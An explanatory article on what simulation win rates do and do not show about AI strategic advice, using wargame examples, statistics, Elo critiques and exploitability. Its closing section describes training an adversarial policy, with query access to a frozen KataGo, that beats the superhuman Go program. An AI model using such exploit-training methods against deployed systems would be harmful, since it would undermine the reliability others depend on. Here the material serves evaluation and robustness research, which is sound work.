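# What simulation win rates reveal about the quality of AI strategic advice

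## What is a simulation win rate, and what is it supposed to show about advice?

A simulation win rate is the share of simulated contests that a system wins, under a stated rule for winning and against stated opponents. Programmers have scored chess programs in much this way for decades, and armed forces and AI researchers now calculate win rates from simulated battles and crises. A high win rate looks like a reason to trust the system's strategic advice, meaning the courses of action it recommends, with reasons, to a person who faces thinking opponents.

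Simulation win rates are attractive because advice about real wars is very hard to score. Wars are rare, each differs from the last, and a government that follows one plan never finds out how the rejected plan would have gone. A computer can simulate both plans a thousand times and count how often each one wins.

### A small border crisis

In an invented example, two neighbouring countries, Aldia and Borra, both claim Merrow, a town beside the only bridge over their border river. Aldia's troops hold Merrow at the start. The game lasts ten turns, each representing one day. On every turn, each player secretly picks one order: wait, reinforce, attack, bombard, or offer a ceasefire, which takes effect only if both sides offer it on the same turn.

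This is a wargame, a structured exercise in which opposing players make decisions in a simulated conflict and a person or program decides the outcome of each move, which is called adjudication. Organisers adjudicate with rules, dice, a computer model, a human umpire or a language model (a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text after training on huge amounts of it). The Merrow game uses a simulator, a computer model that calculates what follows from the players' actions. It holds figures for how fast brigades move, how many soldiers a bombardment kills and how often two attacking brigades beat one defending brigade, and it draws random numbers to settle each fight.

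The game also needs a win condition, the rule that determines who wins. In the Merrow game, whoever has troops in the town at the end of day ten wins. If an AI system plays Aldia in 100 games against a set of programmed opponents and still holds the town in 70 of them, its win rate is 70 per cent. A win counts the same whether Aldia loses half its army or nobody fires a shot.

### Who plays, and who decides what happened

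The same crisis could be played without a computer. In 1824 Georg von Reisswitz, a Prussian officer, showed his army's General Staff a game called Kriegsspiel, which had accurate maps, tables of marching speeds and dice for combat. Many officers found the rules a burden, and later in the century reformers developed "free" Kriegsspiel, in which an umpire sets the tables aside and rules on each move from experience. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes the same trade-off in the college's own seminars: strict rules make a scenario less realistic and take up teaching time, while free adjudication depends on a skilled umpire. In a seminar version of Merrow, the umpire could rule that Borra's attack fails because the old bridge will not carry tanks, even though no rule mentions the weight of tanks.

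Rule-based computer simulations lack that freedom, but they can be repeated many times. The Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), widely used across the US defence community, models weapons platforms and calculates how they fare in a scenario that an analyst has coded. Large win counts depend on this kind of software, because playing a three-day seminar game a hundred times would take 300 days. Some wargames combine the two forms. Air Combat Command reported that in an Air Force wargame on a system called WarMatrix, human participants made more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time, and physics-based simulation informed the adjudication.

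Language models now serve in wargames as both players and adjudicators. In the War College's Pacific Strategy exercise, student teams spend three days playing out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Each team briefs a plan and submits several pages of text. The instructors give both plans and the course material to a language model, which identifies where the plans conflict and recommends an outcome. In the first trial, the instructors gave the model no criteria, and it based its rulings on three of its own: the balance between risk and decisiveness, how well a plan combined different kinds of forces, and how it dealt with allies. For large battles, the faculty decided the result and the model filled in the losses. Instructors also had to correct facts the model invented, and they deliberately changed some outcomes, for instance to make students spend resources on recovering a disabled ship.

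Changing a simulation's outcome on purpose can be sound teaching, but it would make the win rate useless for comparing strategies. If a team loses because its instructor wanted it to practise salvage, the loss doesn't show that its strategy was worse than its rival's.

Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and classified them partly by how much creativity each game allows its players and adjudicators. The Merrow program, with five orders and fixed arithmetic, is at the closed end of that range, and Pacific Strategy is near the open end. Anybody can count wins in Merrow, but in an open game somebody first has to judge what counts as a win, so the win rate mixes the judge's opinions with the player's skill. Matlin and colleagues hold that AI systems are rapidly approaching human experts in strategic planning and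 will one day surpass them, which would make it more important to interpret win rates correctly.

### From learning to scoring

Professional wargames did not begin as contests for a score. Chess-like war games before Kriegsspiel had fixed win conditions, such as taking the enemy's fortress. In Kriegsspiel, Reisswitz let the umpire decide whether to set a goal and what it should be, and he thought that winning and losing in the parlour-game sense had no place in the exercise. In a 1914 passage that War Room reprints, a *Scientific American* correspondent wrote that officers working over a map at the US Army War College did so "not played as a game, to see who will win", but for results and experience, and that they meant to profit from their mistakes. The Air Force Wargaming Institute's *AFWI Wargame Compendium*, from the 2022–2023 academic year, still defines a wargame without mentioning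 victory, as a research model that generates new data from which analysts develop insights or options for a sponsor's problem.

Losing a game can serve those purposes better than winning. In the 1920s, American planners hoped to beat Japan quickly by sailing a fleet straight across the Pacific. The plan kept failing in wargames, so the players' win rate was poor, but the failures were valuable because they pointed to a long war of attrition in which the fleet would need bases in the western Pacific for supply and repair.

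Scores matter more in several current projects, including the US Marine Corps' Mindgame Tournament, announced in October 2026. Harper (2026) reported in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to play online against an AI adversary, in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The games run on the simulation software Command Professional Edition. Strategy Robot, a company, built the adversary using techniques from computational game theory, and Marine Corps officials promise that it will adapt during play instead of following a script. The tournament is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so a final tally is months away.

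Mindgame also includes a language model with which players can discuss a finished game and look for ways to make better decisions. This model is separate from the adversary that plays the games, so the adversary's wins are evidence about how well the adversary plays, not about how good the model's advice is.

The Pentagon has begun to test people by simulated performance. *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a Joint Warfighter Evaluation for colonels and Navy captains who are candidates for promotion to general or admiral. It is meant to measure planning, decision-making and leadership under simulated combat conditions. Undersecretary Anthony Tata had argued in a 28 May memo, confirmed as authentic by Task & Purpose, that modern war demands a rigorous and standardised way of evaluating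 such officers. Each service will choose its own format. *Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions* (Davis, 2026), which summarises a report in The Hill, lists written exams, digital wargames, interactive simulations and AI-enabled evaluations.

The Pentagon makes the same inference about people, from conduct in a simulated fight to fitness for a real one, but it does so cautiously, using the evaluation to supplement the existing promotion process. Lt. Gen. Thomas Savage, who heads Marine Corps training, called it "an objective data point that complements what we already know" about an officer, according to *Marine Corps plans new warfighter test for future generals* (Terrill, 2026). The services already have a file on each officer's command assignments, performance reports and operational experience. An AI system usually has no such file, so anyone judging it has to rely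 far more on its simulated record.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research centre in Maryland, links simulator and advice even more directly. In a typical wargame, according to the laboratory's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, an analyst writes a concept of operations (a description of how forces will behave), codes it into the simulator AFSIM and examines the output to find the best performers. The laboratory's team had a language model do this work in a loop with the simulator, and found that it could. Their scenario has two friendly players and one enemy, any of whom can be a person or a language model. The team has been able to get a new scenario running in under two weeks.

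Bob Chalmers, the project's technical lead, compares the AI to officers whom a commander asks for three plans, except that the AI would work through thousands of variations. He adds that commanders will need to see that its suggestions rest on sound reasoning and assumptions. This matters because errors in AFSIM can affect which plans score best, and those may be the only plans a commander sees.

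The Air Force intends to use AI in a similar way for both sides of its wargames. Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis, said on 30 November that the tools for exploring friendly courses of action work equally well for the enemy's (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He conceded that the fog of war, the confusion of commanders who cannot see what is going on, "is not something we really know how to incorporate".

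Simulations are already used to rank sources of tactics. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) describes a German project, with 5,000 wargame runs, that simulated fights between fleets of uncrewed vessels. Tactics from language models usually lost to tactics from specialised AI agents. On its own, the result concerns only fights inside one simulation, though a navy could read it as a reason to take its tactics from the specialised agents.

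### A win is an outcome

Decision analysis, a field the engineer Ronald Howard named in the 1960s, distinguishes the quality of a decision from the quality of its outcome. A decision is good if it fits what the person making it knew and wanted at the time. Because chance also affects the outcome, a good decision can lead to a result the person is unhappy with, and a bad one can lead to a result they are glad of.

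Suppose it is day ten in Merrow and Aldia still holds the town. In the simulator, Aldia has an 80 per cent chance of keeping it if it waits behind its defences, and a 50 per cent chance if it sends its troops over the bridge to attack. Only winning counts, so waiting is the better decision. Suppose one player waits and another attacks, each in a single separate game. There is a 40 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.5) that the waiting player wins and the attacker loses, and a 50 per cent chance that both get the same result. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, only the attacker wins, which makes the worse decision look better.

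People judge decisions partly by how they turn out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey ran five experiments in which students read about other people's medical decisions and money gambles. The students knew everything relevant that the decider had known, plus the outcome. When the outcome was good, they rated the thinking as better and the decider as more competent, and were more willing to let that person decide for them. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their ratings were affected anyway. Trusting an adviser is much like letting someone else decide for you, so the same bias applies to anyone impressed by a single victory.

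A win rate is much better evidence than a win, because repetition averages out the luck. Over many games the player who waits keeps Merrow about 80 times in 100 and the attacker about 50, and the difference is plain. But the average settles on one particular quantity. Decision analysts value a plan by adding up, over everything that might happen, the probability of each outcome multiplied by its worth to the decider:

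value of a plan = Σ (probability of the outcome, given the plan) × (worth of the outcome)

A win rate estimates this sum in the special case where the probabilities come from the simulator and the opponents in it, and an outcome is worth 1 if it is a win and 0 otherwise. A minister in the real Aldia faces the real probabilities and has views about how many lives the town is worth.

### Five steps from a win rate to advice

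Getting from a 70 per cent win rate in Merrow to trust in the system's advice therefore takes several separate inferences.

1. From the count to skill in this game. Aldia starts in possession of the town, so a player who does nothing but wait might win 60 games in 100. The ten extra wins could be skill or a lucky run of random numbers.
2. From these opponents to others. The programmed Borras may all attack on day three. A human commander who notices that the system answers every bombardment by reinforcing could turn the habit against it.
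3. From the simulator to the world. If simulated brigades cross the bridge faster than real ones, the system may rely on a counter-attack that works only in software. Militaries try to catch such errors through validation, which checks that a model is accurate enough for its intended use. Playing more games does not remove them.
4. From winning to what the decider wants. The minister might rather lose Merrow than hold it at the cost of a wider war, and the win condition ranks those two results the other way round. Researchers have begun to run tournaments between language models that show how they behave when a game rewards winning.
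5. From playing to advising. A system that plays Aldia gives its own orders on every turn. An adviser has to put a plan and its reasons to somebody else, who may misunderstand it, object to it or carry out half of it, and who needs to know how sure the adviser is.

How many of these steps must hold depends on the use. Marines who want a demanding opponent to train against need the first two, and enough of the third that training does not teach them habits that would fail in a real fight. A commander choosing among plans from a language model coupled to AFSIM needs all five. If any one fails, the score does not support the advice, though the advice may still be good.

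## How much does a win rate say about skill in the game itself?

A system that has won 70 of 100 Merrow games as Aldia might not win 70 of the next 100. Luck in the fights makes the observed rate vary around an underlying rate, the share the system would win if the games went on for ever. Statisticians call this sampling error and describe it with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions, captures the underlying rate 95 per cent of the time.

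### How many games are enough?

For small numbers of games a good choice is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If a system wins a share p of n games, the two ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent. Take a system that wins 8 games out of 12, as one language model did in a recent tournament between such models. Here p is 0.667 and z² is 3.84, so the middle of the interval is (0.667 + 0.160) / 1.320 = 0.626. The distance to either end is 1.96 × √(0.0185 + 0.0067) / 1.320 = 0.236. A headline would give the win rate as 67 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from 39 to 86 per cent. A player with no edge at all, who wins half its games in the long run, would win at least 8 of 12 about one time in five.

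Telling a player whose true rate is 60 per cent from one whose rate is 50 takes far more than 12 games. By the usual conventions, the test should raise a false alarm no more than 5 per cent of the time and detect a real difference 80 per cent of the time (statisticians call this 80 per cent power). The number of games is then

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

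This treats the 50 per cent as known. If the evaluator has to measure both players against the same opponents, each must play about 390 games.

If a system wins 70 of 100 games in Merrow, the interval for its win rate is about 60 to 78 per cent. A player who only waits might win 60 per cent of games. If that figure is exact, the system has barely shown some skill. If it is also estimated from 100 games, the ten-point gap has an interval of roughly −3 to +23 points, and the evaluator can't rule out that the system plays no better than the player who only waits.

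Published rankings often rest on fewer games than this. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had language models play 18 games each of the real-time strategy game StarCraft: Brood War and gave their win rates to a decimal place. A record of 12 wins and 6 losses appears as 66.7 per cent, but its interval runs from 44 to 84 per cent. OpenAI's 5.6 Sol won 13 games at medium reasoning effort, 12 at low and 11 at the highest setting listed. A difference of two wins in 18 is well within luck. Swerdlow suggests that thinking for longer may hurt a model because the game doesn't stop while it thinks, which is a sensible idea, and older models did get destroyed while they were thinking. But the newer model Astra did best at the highest setting, with 18 wins against 16 at medium and 14 at low. Astra cost $10.54 a game at that setting, so 390 games would cost about $4,100.

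The formulas also assume that games are independent, which isn't always true. In McPheeters (2026), *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, a language model gets one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft, and its score is the average of five such attempts. If one attempt leaves a bad bug in the program, that program will lose game after game for the same reason. Suppose each of the five programs plays 100 games, and the results of games played by the same program have a correlation of only 0.1. The 500 games then provide about as much information about the model's ability as 46 independent ones.

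### What an average can hide

Even a precise win rate may average very different results. In *WGSR-Bench*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested language models with material from MiaoSuan, a wargaming platform with more than 400,000 recorded battles. They also built an agent around a model from the Chinese company Zhipu and ran it in 16 scenarios, each against two opponents listed as "red demo" and "blue demo". In one scenario, the agent won none of its games against the red opponent and all of its games against the blue one. The table gives the average as 0.50, which on its own would wrongly suggest that the agent and its opponents were evenly matched.

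A gap that wide is unlikely to be luck. All the rates in the table are whole tenths, which suggests ten games for each. If so, the confidence interval is 0 to 28 per cent for the zero and 72 to 100 per cent for the perfect score. Other averages also combine very different rates. Four scenarios average 0.45, but the underlying rates are 0.40 and 0.50 in one of them and 0.10 and 0.80 in another.

Over all 16 scenarios, the agent won 19 per cent of its games against the red opponent and 63 per cent against the blue. Red and blue are the customary names for the sides in a wargame, so the agent presumably fought from the opposite side each time. Either the scenarios favour one side or one of the demo programs is weaker than the other, but the table doesn't show which. Having the demo programs play each other would be a simple check. If red usually won, much of the agent's poor record against red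 would be due to the starting position or the opponent's strength.

It is also unclear how much these win rates reflect the language model's skill, because rule-based functions did this agent's planning. Yin and colleagues think win-or-loss scoring is too narrow because strategic reasoning combines several abilities, and most of their benchmark consists of 1,208 questions that test these abilities separately. On questions about choosing a plan, which another language model graded, GPT-4.1 scored 60, compared with 45 for average human players and 92 for elite ones. On questions about an opponent's attitude to risk and reward, the best model tested scored 49, compared with 78 for people with no special training. These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. But a model can evidently beat ordinary people at one part of strategy and do much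 worse than them at another, and a single win rate would not separate the two.

Averages over a long list of opponents have the same weakness. In McPheeters's benchmark, the models' programs play a roster of competitive programs written by people. GPT-6 Astra comes top, ahead of three models that score between 37 and 39 per cent, but its programs win only 7 per cent of their games against the three strongest opponents. Adding weak opponents to the roster would raise every model's score without making any model better at StarCraft.

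A model can win every game in a tournament without playing well. Astra at its highest setting won all 18 of its games against other language models in Swerdlow's tournament, but Swerdlow judges that none of the models played beyond a beginner level.

### When strength runs in a circle

Opponents can also differ in style, and a single scale of strength can't always capture which style beats which. Imagine three programs that play Merrow and swap sides after every game. Program A bombards whenever it can, B masses its brigades for one big attack, and C spreads its brigades thinly. A's shells catch B's massed troops, B's attack breaks through C's thin line, and C loses few soldiers to A's bombardment. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70 per cent of games. Game theorists call such a relation non-transitive, as in rock, paper, scissors.

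A's win rate now depends on whom it happens to meet. In an opponent pool (the set of adversaries behind a win rate) made up of 80 per cent B and 20 per cent C, it is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

and if the shares of B and C are swapped it falls to 0.38. A has not changed at all, and more games would only make each figure more precise. An evaluator who reported either one as "A's strength" would really be reporting a fact about the guest list.

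Many rankings of game-playing systems use Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has one number R, and the predicted chance that A beats B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In Elo, a 70 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a rating gap of about 147 points. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time. If A has played only B, and B has also played C, Elo puts A 147 points above B and B 147 above C, so it predicts that A will beat C 84 per cent of the time. The true figure is 30 per cent. Once all three have played each other equally often, their ratings are equal, and Elo wrongly predicts 50 per cent for every match. Entering duplicates also changes the ratings. Adding three extra copies of B to the tournament moves A into first place, and adding three extra copies of C instead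 moves B into first.

David Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind described these problems in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). They showed how to split a table of results into a part that one rating per player can express and a cyclic part that such ratings miss. As an alternative to Elo, they proposed Nash averaging, which scores each player against an equilibrium mixture of the players, one that nobody can exploit. Adding copies of a program doesn't change anyone's score, because the copies share the original's weight in the mixture.

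How much this matters depends on the game and the level of play. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that cycles are most common among middling players and become rarer towards the very top and bottom. If that holds for wargames, the worry is greatest for systems that are competent but not superb. Quentin Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gauthier Gidel found in *On the Limitations of the Elo* (2023) that Elo can also go wrong in some games without cycles, because it assumes that the gap in strength between players A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

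The easiest remedy is to publish the whole table of who beat whom. A commander could then look up the row that most resembles the enemy they face, instead of relying on an average over opponents nobody expects to fight. The table covers only the opponents in it, so it doesn't measure exploitability, which is how badly a system would do against an adversary who looks for its weakness.

### The best of a hundred plans

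Military planners often use a simulator to compare many plans and keep the best, as the Johns Hopkins laboratory hopes to do with AI. Choosing a plan this way creates a problem that doesn't arise when someone tests a single plan.

Suppose an AI system writes 100 plans for Aldia, each with a true win rate of 50 per cent, and an analyst simulates each plan 100 times. The sampling error of each result has a standard deviation of five percentage points, so most plans will win between 45 and 55 per cent of their simulations, and the luckiest will win about 62 per cent. The analyst, who sees only the results, presents that plan to the minister as the best of the hundred and cites its 62 per cent win rate as evidence, although it is no better than the others. With 1,000 such plans, the luckiest would win about 66 per cent.

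The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if each estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the top-ranked plan is too high on average, because overrated plans are more likely to rank first. People who follow such plans should expect them to do worse than estimated.

More runs do reduce the error that comes from luck. If the analyst simulates each plan 10,000 times, the winner will show only about 51 per cent. Rerunning just the winning plan with new random numbers takes less computation and would bring it back to around 50. Smith and Winkler recommend moving every estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand, and moving noisy estimates further. If the true win rates of plans of this kind vary around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of five points, a plan that wins 62 of 100 runs should be estimated at about 56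 per cent.

None of these remedies reduces model error, the difference between how the simulator behaves and how the world behaves. Suppose every plan would win 50 per cent of the time in a real war, and the simulated win rate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of five points. The best of 100 plans will again have a simulated win rate of about 62 per cent, even after a million runs. In Merrow, if simulated brigades cross the bridge too fast, plans that depend on a quick crossing will fill the top of the list. Searching more plans makes this worse, because it gives more chances to find one that benefits from the error.

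Such mistakes can be very simple. *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (Chretien, 2026) describes how a retired US Army officer turned his own board game about military supply into a computer simulation, with AI helping to write the code. The first version measured supply routes in straight lines, so lorries in effect drove through mountains. Every campaign in that version contained this error, and the win rate across a thousand of them would still have been stable. Chretien noticed the error by checking whether individual games made sense. He corrected the rules, ran the campaigns again, and found "ghost trucks" and artificial stalemates in the same way. He concludes that the absurd outcomes and the corrections taught him more than the final tables of win rates.

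### Five thousand sea battles

The German fleet simulations in which tactics from language models usually lost, part of the GhostPlay@Sea project, are a useful case because they had many runs but also most of these difficulties. According to hartpunkt's *Forschungsprojekt GhostPlay zeigt Vorteile bei KI-gestützter Taktikentwicklung* (2026), the AI company 21strategies presented the project in Berlin on 5 November with Helmut Schmidt University, the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, and industrial partners including TKMS Atlas Elektronik, Hensoldt and Rheinmetall. These companies have a commercial interest in showing that specialised military AI is valuable.

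*First test* (Monroy, 2026) describes how the partners built a virtual sea battlefield and ran more than 5,000 simulations, combining uncrewed surface vessels, reconnaissance drones and attack drones with crewed systems. They varied the equipment and weapons between scenarios. An AI opponent adapted its behaviour and developed its own tactics, which makes it a tougher test than a fixed script. According to Defense.info's summary, the main finding was that the number and quality of the vessels and drones mattered less than how well their capabilities worked together.

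If all 5,000 runs had been fights between one language model and one specialised agent, the sampling error would be about 1.4 percentage points either way, so even a 55 to 45 lead would be too large to put down to luck. But the runs also had to cover different forces, weapons and scenarios. If they were spread evenly over 50 set-ups, each would have 100 runs and an error of about ten points either way. A specialised agent that "usually" wins might have a small lead in every set-up, or it might win easily in most and lose in the rest. The difference matters a great deal to a navy that expects to fight in one particular set-up.

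A comparison inside one simulator has an advantage over a bare win rate because both contestants fight under the same faulty assumptions, so some of the faults will cancel out. They cancel less well if one contestant has trained in that simulator. The project's AI developed its tactics this way, and Monroy reports that it stopped using weapons that proved ineffective as training went on. If the simulator underrates a weapon, the AI will drop it, and later runs will hold little evidence that the weapon was any good. A language model with general knowledge of naval warfare has had no chance to learn what works in this simulator, so it may lose because it is a poor tactician or because it is unfamiliar with the simulator. If the partners gave it the same practice, further runs there could help to show which.

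The count also can't establish how other language models would do, or how the same ones would do with better instructions and more time. Models have improved so quickly that any report of such a result needs to name the model.

According to Monroy, *Thinking before sinking* (Borchert, Brandlhuber and Dzaack, 2025), a study by members of the project team, found that a purely defensive posture often failed and that an early, coordinated attack greatly raised the success rate. The size of that advantage must depend on how easily simulated ships find and hit each other. If they do so too easily, striking first will look better than it is. Livsey (2025), reviewing the study in *Thinking Before Sinking*, welcomed a team that was actually trying to make AI work in combat, but thought its results "may be slightly more equivocal than they think". The partners say that a first test has taken place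 off the Danish coast, but Monroy says it is unclear which technology they tried.

A large number of runs can make a result seem well supported. In an earlier GhostPlay study for the German army's development office, *Erfolg braucht Taktik* ("success needs tactics"), Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal simulated more than 1.2 million drone attacks on ground-based air defences. They found that a swarm of 12 to 16 coordinated drones was more likely to succeed than a swarm of 100 uncoordinated ones. They argue that such results no longer depend on the possibly biased judgement of analysts, because the computer calculates each scenario and adds up the outcomes.

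With 1.2 million runs, there is almost no sampling error, and using opponents that learn for themselves removes one way an analyst's expectations could affect the result. But the simulation's inputs all still depend on analysts' judgement, including the range and sensors of the drones and air defences, the choice of a stretch of Bavarian countryside as the battlefield and the definition of success. The team checked some of this work, for instance by having professional drone pilots fly in the simulator. Even so, one of the tactics the team recommends, in which drones find a target and guide a missile to it, depends on the drones flying very low. Borchert and colleagues note that, according to public information, drones of this type cannot yet do that.

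## Does a winning system keep winning when opponents adapt?

An enemy can study a system's past fights to prepare for the next one. Most simulated opponents don't do this, and instead follow a script or learn to play well in general. A high win rate against them therefore doesn't measure the system's exploitability, which is how badly it would do against the opponent best suited to beat it.

### A town with two ways in

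Suppose the Merrow game came down to a single decision. Borra can attack over the bridge or land troops from boats, and Aldia has enough soldiers to guard only one of the two properly. Neither side sees the other's choice in advance. Aldia's chances of keeping the town are:

| | Borra uses the bridge | Borra uses boats |
|---|---|---|
| Aldia guards the bridge | 90% | 40% |
| Aldia guards the landing place | 30% | 80% |

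One program always guards the bridge. It wins 90 per cent of games when Borra uses the bridge and 40 per cent when Borra sends boats. The evaluator's simulated Borras use the bridge nine times in ten, so the program wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85 per cent of its games. A Borra that has noticed that the program always guards the bridge will send boats every time, and the win rate will fall to 40 per cent.

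Another program tosses a coin to decide what to guard. It wins 60 per cent of its games if Borra uses the bridge (half of 90 plus half of 30) and 60 per cent if Borra uses boats (half of 40 plus half of 80). Learning its habits gains Borra nothing. Borra can also hold Aldia to 60 per cent, by using the bridge 40 per cent of the time and boats the rest. When both sides play this way, neither can do better by changing its own plan, which makes the pair of plans a Nash equilibrium. Aldia's 60 per cent is called the value of the game, and

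exploitability = value of the game − result against the best-suited opponent

This is 60 − 60 = 0 percentage points for the coin-tosser and 60 − 40 = 20 for the bridge guard. Ranking the two by win rate puts the bridge guard first, 85% to 60%, although it is the worse choice against an enemy who adapts.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) explains that a player who sticks to the equilibrium gives up extra wins against a predictable opponent. A program could compromise by guarding the bridge three times in four, which would win 72.5 per cent against the evaluator's pool and at least 50 per cent against any opponent. Poker researchers use a method called the restricted Nash response to choose such compromises. The method assumes that the opponent follows a predicted pattern with some set probability and is otherwise free to do anything.

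The equilibrium protects Aldia because the game has two players and is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. At the equilibrium, Borra can't gain by changing its plan, so no change it makes can hurt Aldia.

That argument fails with three players. Suppose Aldia, Borra and a third country, Cestia, each secretly name an ally, and any two that name each other take a province from the one left out. If Aldia and Borra name each other and Cestia names Aldia, their choices form an equilibrium, because no country can do better by changing only its own choice. But if Borra and Cestia name each other instead, Aldia loses a province even though it made its equilibrium choice by naming Borra.

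The argument also fails when players share some interests. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash. Everyone keeping left and everyone keeping right are both equilibria, so a driver who has perfectly learned to keep left is still dangerous in a country where people keep right.

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a game as large as Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. Researchers instead estimate it by freezing a system and training another program solely to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this with Solly, an AI player of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The trained opponents' average winnings dropped to about 0.25 units a round against the more advanced versions of Solly, so practice had made Solly harder to exploit. This test gives only a minimum estimate of exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might win more.

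### Ataraxos against the champion

The strongest recent evidence from a two-player game comes from Stratego, a board wargame. Each player has 40 pieces, including soldiers of various ranks, bombs and a flag, and wins by capturing the enemy's flag. Players see where the enemy's pieces stand but learn what a piece is only when it fights. A game can last 2,000 moves.

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, reached the top three on the online platform Gravon in 2022. Its training method aimed at a Nash equilibrium, according to Popular Science's *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who played DeepNash, said in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that he had never seen or heard of a program that came close to beating an experienced player in a match. But it remained unclear after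 DeepNash whether a program could beat the best players.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) announced a Stratego program called Ataraxos in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. The team, from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University and Stanford, published the work in *Nature* on 30 September 2026. Ataraxos learned by self-play, playing 163 million games against copies of itself. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which quotes a report in Ars Technica, explains the basic idea, which is that training made moves more frequent if they led to wins and rarer if they led to losses.

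When a program learns by playing against copies of itself, hidden information tends to make its strategy cycle. If the program starts to bluff often, its copies learn to call the bluffs, and bluffing stops working. The copies then stop checking for bluffs, and bluffing works again. One of the researchers said in Zewe (2026), *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, "The more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it." The team made large changes to the program's strategy early in training and small ones later, which helped it stabilize.

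Ataraxos also looks ahead before each move, which DeepNash could not do because there are too many possible arrangements of hidden pieces. A second neural network predicts the identities of the opponent's pieces from how they have moved. In Stratego, for instance, a piece that has moved can't be a bomb or the flag. Ataraxos samples plausible arrangements, plays out its candidate moves in each, and uses the results to choose a move.

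Training took one week on 16 graphics processors, and the guessing network took four days on another four. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand dollars and estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. DeepNash also needed about 34 times as many games.

Ataraxos then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, says the margins between top players are usually very thin because players must take risks. If each side had had an even chance of winning each of the 16 decisive games, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of them in about one in 3,900 series.

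This result is more informative than most because Ataraxos played a fixed strategy and Niemeijer knew it. A fixed strategy can still leave some moves to chance, as the coin-tosser in Merrow does, provided that the odds stay the same. Niemeijer could try an idea in one game and use it again in the next if it worked. De Boer considered this a large handicap for the program, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. The series lasted three weeks, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026), so Niemeijer also had time to think between games. He won only once, so he evidently found no way to beat the program repeatedly.

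The team's other results make luck or one player's bad form an unlikely explanation. At the 2025 Stratego world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against participants who challenged it. The same design beat three world champions at the Barrage variant of Stratego and the best existing programs at the Chinese card game dou dizhu.

Still, a program trained to beat Ataraxos could try millions of ideas, where a person can try only a few in 20 games. It could look for odd ways of moving pieces that mislead the guessing network, which a human champion with sound habits might never try. Training such a program might be cheap. In the best-known attack of this kind, on a Go program, the attackers used about 14 per cent as much computing as the program they attacked. The same share of Ataraxos's budget would be a few hundred dollars, though practice games would be slower and more expensive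 because Ataraxos searches before every move.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a case in which a human had more time to adapt. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The program came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder, and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The first of these players had 256 games to learn how the program plays and still lost 74 per cent of them. The total doesn't show whether he was catching up, so his early games would need to be compared with his late ones.

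### The ring in Go

A program can win every game against professionals and still have a serious weakness. The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. People later beat it and several other superhuman programs with a strategy that researchers had found by attacking KataGo, a stronger program.

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but could affect the games only by making legal moves. It won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best humans, yet the adversary itself lost to human amateurs.

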